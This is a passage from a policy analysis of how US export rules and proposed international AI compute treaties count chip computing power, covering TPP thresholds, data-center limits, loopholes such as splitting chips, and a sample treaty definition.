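A buyer could also have split its order among several companies it owned. The small-order exception applied to each recipient, and chips bought under it did not count against the country's allocation. Thirty companies could each have received about 1,700 H100s in a year, for a total of about 51,000, more than the country's three-year allocation. To prevent this, BIS would have had to find out whether the companies had the same owner.

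Splitting the chips would also have evaded the limit. The rule counted only the TPP of items already subject to certain export restrictions, so a million packages with a TPP of 1,500 each would have added nothing to an allocation, although their combined TPP equals that of almost 95,000 H100s.

Elsewhere in the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described a total without this gap. Under the Notified Advanced Computing exception, exporters would have had to report the computing power a planned cluster would have when complete, measured as the aggregate TPP "of all chips used in the cluster". That includes weak chips and chips from other suppliers. However, this was only a question on a form for exporters of controlled chips, so it would not have applied to a buyer who used none.

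BIS formally rescinded the allocations in November 2026 without ever enforcing them. They therefore provide no evidence about how buyers respond to such limits, but they do show how BIS would have counted total computing power.

### The limit of 12,000,000 TPP for data centers

The November 2026 rule counts the computing power that a data center supplies to certain customers. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if it knows that the data center will supply such companies with more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. In H100s, that is:

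12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

It takes 758 H100s to exceed the limit, or 215 B300s, which have a TPP of 56,000 each. That many B300s fill about three racks of 72.

In 2009, BIS had issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, and it had confirmed this view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under this view, a Chinese company that could not import H100s could still rent them in a third country.

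BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Officials review license applications case by case. The requirement also applies if a data center starts serving these customers after it has received the chips. Data centers that were already above the limit have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a license. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users.

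The limit applies to the computing power rented to a customer, not to the size of the data center. An operator with 100,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without a license under this rule, but an operator with only 800 needs a license to rent all of them to that company.

To keep operators from dividing a large installation into small ones, BIS also adds up computing power across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents 400 H100s to a Chinese company at each of two sites. Each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP. If the sites are linked, the total is about 12.7 million TPP and the operator is over the limit.

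BIS's explanation is ambiguous about whether to add up different customers' computing power. It refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". If 12 unrelated Chinese companies each rent 80 H100s, each has about 1.3 million TPP, and together they have 15.2 million. Counting them together is safer for an operator and better fits a limit on what the data center supplies.

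### Which chips enter the data-center sum

The license requirement covers only hardware in 3A090 and the related entries, and BIS says it aims to restrict remote access to large volumes of advanced semiconductors. The 12,000,000 TPP therefore very likely includes only chips that reach the 3A090 limits.

If so, a data center can take the computing power of 1,000 H100s in or out of the total by choosing different packages:

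| Hardware rented to a Chinese company | Packages | Actual total TPP | TPP that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 1,000 | 15.8 million | 15.8 million |
| Quarters of an H100 | 4,000 | 15.8 million | 15.8 million |
| Nvidia H20s | 6,686 | 15.8 million | 0 |
| Tenths of an H100 | 10,000 | 15.8 million | 0 |

Quarters of an H100 count because their performance density puts them in the upper tier. H20s and tenths of an H100 fall below the limits in 3A090, so a total that includes only chips meeting those limits leaves them out. Limiting that total therefore does not prevent someone from splitting chips into pieces that fall below the per-chip floor.

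A broader reading, under which every chip in the data center counts, would make a difference only in facilities that mix controlled and uncontrolled chips. Suppose a data center rents 500 H100s and 5,000 packages with a TPP of 1,500 each to a Chinese company. The H100s supply 7.9 million TPP and the smaller packages 7.5 million. The data center is under the limit on the narrow reading, but on the broader one it supplies 15.4 million TPP and the exporter of the H100s needs a license. A data center with only the small packages would need no license on either reading, since none of its hardware is controlled.

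To close the gap, BIS would therefore have to count weak chips toward the total and apply the license requirement to those chips once the total is above the limit, as the supercomputer rule does.

A limit on total computing power can have a much lower floor than a per-chip limit. The per-chip floor of 1,600 TPP exempts small products such as the video-recognition card, which has a TPP of 800. An operator would need more than 15,000 of those cards to exceed a total limit of 12,000,000 TPP with them alone, and anyone who rents out that many can reasonably be expected to count them. A floor is still useful because without one the operator would have to count every office laptop and network controller. A floor of 100 TPP would exclude most of these, and a designer would have to split an H100 into 159 parts to get below it.

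### Objections about measurement

An exporter can calculate a chip's TPP once from its design, but the computing power that a data center supplies to one customer can change every hour. A company might rent 2,000 H100s for one weekend and 100 for the rest of the year. Its average use would be far below the limit, but its peak would be 31.7 million TPP.

Using the peak is the natural reading of a limit on TPP, which measures speed, not the amount of work done. But a limit on speed lets a patient customer do a great deal. Including the stages after the main run, DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU-hours to train its V3 model on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. With 757 of them, the same work would take:

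2,788,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 3,683 hours, or 153 days

A Chinese company could therefore train a model of that size in about five months at a data center that stays below the limit. A cap on chip-hours would address this, though operators would have to keep long-term records of use. Cloud companies already measure use for billing, so trust and access to the records are bigger obstacles than the technology.

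TPP also distorts comparisons between generations of chips, because the B300's high score is based on its 4-bit performance. A data center just under the limit can supply either 214 B300s, with a combined 7.7 million TPP at 8 bits, or 757 H100s, with almost 12 million. A customer that trains at 8 bits therefore gets about a third less computing power under the limit with the newer chip.

The recommender exemption creates a different difficulty, because the same accelerators can recommend videos in the evening and train a language model at night. An operator cannot tell from the hardware which they are doing, so it has to rely on the customer's description or inspect the customer's software, which most customers would resist.

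Exporters have the least information. A chip seller may know how many accelerators a data center bought, but not who will rent them two years later. BIS partly addresses this by making the data center responsible for later changes in use. It also expects exporters and data centers to check whether customers have direct or indirect owners in the countries concerned. As with the foundry rule, a shell company could make one large customer look like several unrelated ones.

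### Operators with several sites

Large cloud companies routinely connect their data centers to move work between them and keep copies of data. The definition of linked data centers could therefore cover most of a company's network. If a company has 20 linked sites and Chinese customers rent 50 H100s at each, the total is 15.8 million TPP, even though no site supplies more than 0.8 million.

For training, 50 H100s in each of 20 cities are a poor substitute for 1,000 in one building, because the accelerators must constantly exchange data and long-distance connections are far slower than those inside a rack. Distance matters less for serving models to users, because each site can run its own copies. BIS wants to limit the running of advanced models as well as their training, but a single limit for both will be either too strict on scattered sites used for training or too loose on those used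 for serving.

Morrison Foerster advises operators to work out whether BIS may count their sites together, and to consider separating the hardware that serves these customers from the rest. Separation makes the count easier because the operator can point to a fixed group of machines, but spare machines in one group then cannot help with heavy demand in the other.

Separating data centers could also become a way around the limit. An operator might divide its hardware into ten data centers with no network links between them and rent 757 H100s in each to the same Chinese company. The customer would have 7,570 H100s, or about 120 million TPP, which it could use to serve users worldwide. If the customer connected the sites over the internet, they might count as linked data centers, depending on whether BIS considers only the operator's network. The customer could also rent from ten different operators,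 none of which would know about the others.

BIS could reduce this problem by adding up the computing power each customer rents across all data centers, instead of what each data center supplies. Operators would have to report large rentals to BIS, which would combine the figures for companies under the same parent. This would also spare the cloud company with 20 sites if its customers were unrelated and small. Foreign operators might refuse to share customer lists with a US agency, but BIS could make reporting a condition for receiving more chips. Morrison Foerster encourages companies to address the threshold and the method of adding up sites, among other issues, in their comments on the rule.

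## How a compute treaty could define the unit it counts

A treaty's definition is harder to correct than BIS's 1,600 TPP floor, and the parties also have to check the count in each other's buildings.

### Why every floor rewards splitting

A treaty could cap the total TPP of all the hardware in a country. Splitting accelerators would not change this total, but the total would have to include phones and laptops. A billion phones with a TPP of 80 each add up to 80 billion, as much as 5 million H100s, and no inspectorate could check that many phones.

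If a compute treaty counts only devices above a threshold, a designer can split a processor into parts that are each below it, reducing the counted total to zero.

Better drafting cannot remove this conflict. Let v(P) be the amount that the treaty counts for a unit with performance P. The parties want three things:

- Accelerators count, so v(P) is above zero when P is large.
- Phones and laptops do not count, so v is zero for small units.
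- Splitting changes nothing, so v(P) = n × v(P ÷ n).

If n is large enough, each part is as weak as a phone and counts for zero. Then v(P) = n × 0 = 0, so the accelerator does not count either. No formula based only on each unit's performance can meet all three conditions. The treaty's definition also has to depend on something else, such as what a unit contains, what it connects to, who runs it or where it is located.

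Operators can also split hardware to stay under limits set at each higher level, such as the site. If a treaty ignores sites with 16 H100s or fewer, an operator can spread 1,000 H100s over 63 sites. Splitting is less efficient at that level, though, because the links between buildings are slow.

Naval treaties had the same problem a century ago. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for numerical limits. The 1922 treaty capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, but not of warships of 10,000 tons or less. Navies then built cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan capped cruiser tonnage too, but exempted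 ships of 600 tons or less.

### Eight ways to count the same hardware

The table applies eight definitions to one Ascend 910C, one H100 split into ten packages, a hypothetical wafer-sized processor with a TPP of 180,000, and 100 RTX 4090 gaming cards in one building. Figures without a unit are TPP.

| What the treaty counts | Ascend 910C | Ten-part H100 | Wafer-sized processor | 100 gaming cards |
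|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 2 × 6,000 | 10 × 1,583 | 180,000 | 100 × 5,285 |
| Package | 12,000 | 10 × 1,583 | 180,000 | 100 × 5,285 |
| Board as sold | 12,000 or more | 15,832 on one board, 10 × 1,583 on ten | 180,000 | 100 × 5,285 |
| Group with fast links | 12,000 plus its neighbors | 15,832 | 180,000 | 100 × 5,285 |
| Site | 12,000 | 15,832 | 180,000 | 528,500 |
| National total | 12,000 | 15,832 | 180,000 | 528,500 |
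| Logic area | 1,330 mm² | 814 mm² | Up to 70,700 mm² | About 61,000 mm² |
| Wafers, ignoring waste | 0.019 | 0.012 | 1 | 0.86 |

The die is the weakest choice of unit. Under a limit of 8,000 TPP per die, the 910C would be exempt although its package scores 12,000, and its designer would have lost little speed by using two dies. The wafer-sized processor would exceed the limit only because its wafer had not been cut into separate dies.

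Counting packages would handle the 910C but not an H100 split into ten parts. Counting boards as sold would treat the ten parts as one unit if they share a board, but the buyer can mount them separately. A government that builds accelerators for itself sells no boards, so "as sold" would have no clear meaning for it.

A group of accelerators joined by fast links is a much better unit, because split parts are of little use for training without such links. Each tenth of an H100 needed 306 gigabytes per second in the earlier matrix example, so any link threshold below that would count the ten parts as one unit. It would also count Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as one unit of 4.6 million TPP. However, this definition would miss gaming cards, and an operator could change the cables after the inspectors leave.

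A limit per site counts the gaming cards regardless of how they are connected. But an operator can spread its chips across several buildings, so the treaty would have to define what counts as one site. The US rule on linked data centers is one way to do that.

A limit on a country's total compute would not depend on how that compute is divided among chips. The closest working example is the US cap of January 2026, which limits exports of a product to China to half the amount American customers have received. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s, 85 percent of them in the United States, so China could buy up to 850,000. But the cap does not cover small chips or Chinese ones.

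If a treaty counted logic area or wafers, it would not have to define a chip, and splitting an accelerator could not reduce the count. Inspectors would also have few places to visit. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, counted fewer than two dozen factories in the world that could make chips at 14 nanometers or below. But these factories also make phone chips, so the parties would have to decide which wafers count, and a wafer of small accelerator parts might look like an ordinary product.

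High-bandwidth memory may be a better thing to count, because phones and ordinary laptops do not use it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that only three companies make it. Splitting an accelerator can even increase the amount of this memory, because each package needs its own stack. A designer could avoid the count by using a slower type of memory, as gaming cards do, but this would reduce the accelerator's speed.

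A meter inside each accelerator could count the operations themselves. The treaty would still have to specify which chips need one, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that no working prototypes exist.

### What inspectors can count on site

Packages are the easiest unit to count. Manufacturers often burn a serial number into each chip, which inspectors can read from the hardware or through software. Dies sit under a lid, so to count them inspectors would have to X-ray or open a sample of packages. Scher and colleagues note that a 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors X-ray some vehicles leaving missile factories.

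Inspectors can see cables and switches, but only as they are on the day of the visit. They cannot see a chip's total processing performance (TPP), so if the owner has published no specifications, they need to examine the design or run a test program on the chip. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think that estimating a chip's theoretical performance requires no major new research, so getting access to the design or the chip is a bigger obstacle than the method of estimation.

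A site's power supply gives a rough upper bound on its computing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s use about 10 megawatts. Power use is hard to hide from an inspector at the meter, and a split accelerator uses more power than an intact one. But older chips do less computing per megawatt, and other equipment uses electricity too.

Splitting multiplies the inventory. A hall with 100,000 H100s would hold a million packages if the owner split each into ten. Inspectors who rely on random samples would not have more work, however. In Shavit's scheme, chips keep records of their activity, and the number that inspectors must sample depends on this ratio:

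H ÷ (a × T × C)

Here H is the size of the training run that inspectors want to catch, a is the speed of each chip, T is the length of the run and C is the number of chips the owner has. If the owner splits every chip into ten, a falls to a tenth and C rises tenfold, so the ratio stays the same. Shavit calculates that inspectors would need about 2,980 samples a year from 100,000 H100s to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 2.56 × 10²⁴ operations. They would need the same number from a million chips one-tenth as fast, as long as all of them are registered.

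### States with different chips

Per-chip limits favor the state with weaker chips, while quotas of chips, wafers or area favor the other side.

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP per die | 4,000 | 15,832 | 28,000 |
| TPP per package | 8,000 | 15,832 | 56,000 |
| Packages for 1 million TPP | 125 | 64 | 18 |
| Logic area for 1 million TPP | 100,000 mm² | 51,400 mm² | 28,600 mm² |

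Either a limit of 4,800 TPP per die or one of 10,000 TPP per package would cover both Nvidia products but not the Ascend. China could then build a cluster of any size from exempt chips.

If both countries used these designs, an equal quota of wafers would let the United States make about 3.5 times as much computing power as China, and an equal quota of packages would let it make seven times as much. The gap in current output is even larger. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, a very high figure, and still puts their combined computing power at about 5 percent of Nvidia's.

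Each government would therefore have reason to prefer a different unit, and negotiators could present either choice as a technical matter. The sum of TPP is the most even-handed of these measures because it counts a unit of performance the same whoever made the chip, but it is not perfectly neutral. The 910C has 76 percent of the H100's TPP, but *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* puts its performance at only 60 percent of the H100's. If that is right, China would use up part of its allowance on theoretical performance that its chips don't deliver in practice.

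Some American analysts already argue that export rules should keep America's total computing power ahead of China's, instead of keeping China's chips a generation behind (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*).

### MIRI's covered chip clusters

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put large groups of chips under inspection. Its unit is the "H100-equivalent", which it defines as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or a TPP of 15,824. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips that exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in computing capacity, or 16 H100s' worth of memory, which is 1,280 gigabytes. Chips belong to one cluster if any of these is true:

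- They are in the same place.
- The connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, about 3 gigabytes.
- They are networked to work together.

The draft has no minimum performance per chip, so it would catch the ten-part H100. Here is how many units of each kind would form a covered cluster in one room, assuming that each tenth of an H100 has one memory stack of 16 gigabytes:

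| Hardware | Units needed by computing capacity | Units needed by memory |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 17 | 17 |
| B300 | 5 | 5 |
| Ascend 910C (128 GB) | 22 | 11 |
| H20 (96 GB) | 107 | 14 |
| Tenth of an H100 (16 GB) | 160 | 81 |
| RTX 4090 (24 GB) | 48 | 54 |

The memory test makes the definition much stricter on slowed and split chips. It is also stricter on Huawei, because 11 of its 910Cs have only about half the TPP of 16 H100s. *Article II*, a version of the definitions on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the limit by computing capacity alone. Rahman found that developers could stay below a floor of 16 H100s and proposed adding memory to the registration rule (*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026).

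The last row of the table is a problem for the draft. An internet café with 48 good gaming computers would be a covered cluster, although the drafters chose the limit partly to spare ordinary people. A football crowd would also exceed the limit, since it would take only 3,165 phones with a TPP of 80. The draft avoids this by counting only "AI chips", meaning circuits designed primarily for AI or hardware that owners can effectively repurpose. Whether a chip counts therefore depends on a judgment about purpose instead of a numerical floor. The draft leaves the exact definition to an annex, so the hardest part of the drafting remains to be done.

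The two scales also give different answers. A B300 is about 3.5 H100-equivalents by TPP but only about 2.3 by 16-bit speed. Even 16 H100s slightly exceed the stated total of 253,184, because BIS's method gives each a TPP of 15,832, which puts them 128 over. Two governments that distrust each other might not overlook that difference, though a court probably would.

One article forbids parties from breaking up a cluster so that it no longer counts. That covers an operator who moves existing chips into smaller rooms, but it would not clearly cover a company whose products were small from the start. Chips in groups below the limit are allowed to stay outside inspected facilities as long as nobody networks them, rotates them among sites or uses them for banned training.

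Scher and colleagues give several reasons for the number 16. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations. Together they cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors can find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

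Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, by their large cooling plants. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container with no distinctive exterior. The MIRI limit therefore depends more on sales records, informants and domestic police than on foreign observation, and it is weakest against a government that helps hide the chips.

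### Other proposals

Shavit's 2023 scheme tracks individual chips. Factories report every specialized AI chip, an international register records its owner, and each holder of a wafer or die is responsible for it until the next holder receives it. This chain of custody guards well against splitting because the count begins before anyone packages the dies.

The scheme is weaker at deciding which chips to track. Shavit distinguishes AI chips from consumer GPUs mainly by the speed of their links, comparing the H100's 900 gigabytes per second with the RTX 4090's 64. A chip with a tenth of the H100's TPP and the links it needs for training would be far above 64 gigabytes per second. But Nvidia's L2, a server card with almost exactly a tenth of the H100's TPP, has the same link speed as the RTX 4090. The register would therefore include split designs with fast links but could miss those with slow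 ones. Shavit foresaw that large training runs on consumer chips might become practical, and suggested monitoring data centers or high-capacity network switches in that case.

Baker and colleagues count computing power by owner. They call it "large-scale" when one entity controls the equivalent of thousands of high-end AI chips, even across many locations. Splitting an H100 or moving its parts to different cities does not affect this measure. Dividing the ownership could, although a treaty might treat a government and its companies as one owner.

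They deliberately give no exact number, because nothing special happens at any particular size. They also warn that a threshold of tens of chips would cover some consumer hardware, since 100 high-end gaming cards equal 33 H100s. Which chips and clusters to include is on their list of unsolved questions, and the hard cases include gaming cards, older accelerators and general-purpose processors with AI circuits. They suggest that inspectors could guard against a violator who stays just under several limits at once by setting the threshold for each separate check at half the overall limit. Two small violations then could not add up to a large one unnoticed.

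Koopmanschap and Barten compare the thresholds in eight proposals. Only three limit the speed of a cluster: the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing begins | Ban begins |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 16 H100s | No ban by speed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ operations per second (about 100 H100s) | 10¹⁹ (about 10,000) |
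| *Keep the Future Human* | 10¹⁸ (about 1,000) | 10²⁰ (about 100,000) |

The conversions assume 16-bit numbers. At 8 bits an H100 is twice as fast, so half as many H100s would reach each limit. A treaty that counts operations without specifying the bit length would leave a factor of two open to dispute.

All three add up the hardware in a cluster, so they would count an H100 the same whether it was whole or split into ten parts, provided the parts were still a kind of chip they cover. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis leaves out consumer GPUs and general-purpose processors, which makes the problem manageable but assumes an answer to where the floor should be.

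### Remedies and their costs

**A low floor** does not prevent splitting, but it makes splitting expensive.

| Floor (TPP) | Parts needed to hide an H100 | Parts needed to hide a B300 | Ordinary products that would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 10 | 36 | Large gaming cards |
| 400 | 40 | 141 | Most new gaming cards |
| 100 | 159 | 561 | Laptops with built-in AI circuits |

With a limit of 400, a designer has to package and link 40 units instead of ten. But the register must then either include tens of millions of gaming cards or exempt them, and someone will try to exploit the exemption.

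A treaty could instead count small units if their makers **designed them to be linked**. This would catch the ten parts in the matrix example, since a chip with a TPP of 1,583 has no use for 306 gigabytes per second when it runs alone. It would miss parts that use standard connectors. Officials would also need evidence of what a part was designed for, which would be hard to get from a state design bureau that publishes no marketing material.

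**A density test** gives the same result when a chip is split equally, and it is more promising than its US version suggests. Suppose a phone chip has a TPP of 80 on 100 square millimeters. Its density is 0.8 TPP per square millimeter, compared with 19.4 for any equal fraction of an H100, so a threshold of 5 would separate the two at almost any size. Some cameras and cars contain small chips that are as dense as an accelerator, so the treaty would still need a floor, but it could be very low. The main drawbacks are that inspectors must verify die areas and that the test disadvantages states with newer manufacturing processes.

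Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare restrict bandwidth or delay. A treaty could limit its exemption for small chips to those with slow links, which would cover gaming cards but not most split accelerators built for training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests also considering the networking equipment inside servers and the speed of GPU memory. But DeepSeek trained a leading model on chips with reduced links, and serving a model needs much less communication than training one. A link cap would therefore slow violators but not stop them, and it would inconvenience scientists who use fast clusters for other work.

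Finally, **a technical body** could revise the definitions as designs change. In the MIRI draft, the body's director can change the size of a covered cluster at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the council's first members, the United States and China, each have a veto. The draft does not list the definition of an AI chip among the things the director can change this way. If a company found a design outside that definition, lowering the cluster size would not help, because the new chips would still not be counted. The state that benefited from the design could also veto a lasting correction.

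### A sample definition

This draft combines a moderate floor, a density test and a sum over each operator's hardware:

1. A processor is all the connected circuits in one package, or on one piece of silicon that has no package.
2. A processor counts if its TPP is at least 400. It also counts if its TPP is at least 20 and its performance density is at least 5. Circuits that the maker has switched off are included.
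3. An installation is all the counted processors that one operator, or several under common control, keep at one site or use for one task at several sites.
4. Each party declares every installation with a total TPP above 250,000.
5. Each party reports the number and TPP of all counted processors that it makes or imports.
6. A technical body may change these figures for 30 days. Lasting changes need the consent of all parties.

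The two dies of a 910C count together as a TPP of 12,000. Each tenth of an H100 counts because of its TPP, and even a hundredth would count because of its density. A wafer-sized processor with a TPP of 180,000 would not need a declaration on its own, but the maker's country would have to report it. Two of them at the same site would make an installation, as would 48 RTX 4090 cards, so the definition still covers the internet café.

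A determined designer would get around the second clause by adding silicon. Forty parts with a TPP of 396 each escape it if their density is below 5. That requires a little over 3,166 square millimeters of logic in total, almost four times as much as the H100. A company would rarely pay for that, but a government with spare factory capacity and a strong motive might, and the parts would not appear in declarations or production reports.

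The rule that counts switched-off circuits is also open to dispute. It prevents a maker from selling a strong chip as a weak one and restoring it later. But a country with low manufacturing yields has to disable faulty blocks more often, so it would use up its allowance on circuits that can never work. Counting only working circuits would be fairer, but inspectors would have to confirm that nobody could repair or unlock the rest.

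Ordinary products will soon reach the floor. A laptop chip that performs 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 320, so one 25 percent faster would reach the floor of 400. Keeping the floor there would put every shipment of laptops with such chips into the production reports, but raising it to 1,000 would let someone hide an H100 in 16 diluted parts instead of 40.

Those reports would also be inexact. Suppose a country has 20 million gaming cards with an average TPP of 1,500. An error of 5 percent in their combined 30 billion TPP would equal the computing power of about 95,000 H100s. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* says that researchers still lack a precise estimate of how much computing power people could pool from consumer GPUs. The uncertainty extends to leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million are unaccounted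 for.

The third clause depends on how the machines are used. Inspectors at a declared site can examine its network and ask what the machines are doing, but they cannot establish that two undeclared sites share a task until they have found both. An operator who keeps each site below 250,000 TPP breaks the treaty if the sites work together, even though each site's count would look lawful.
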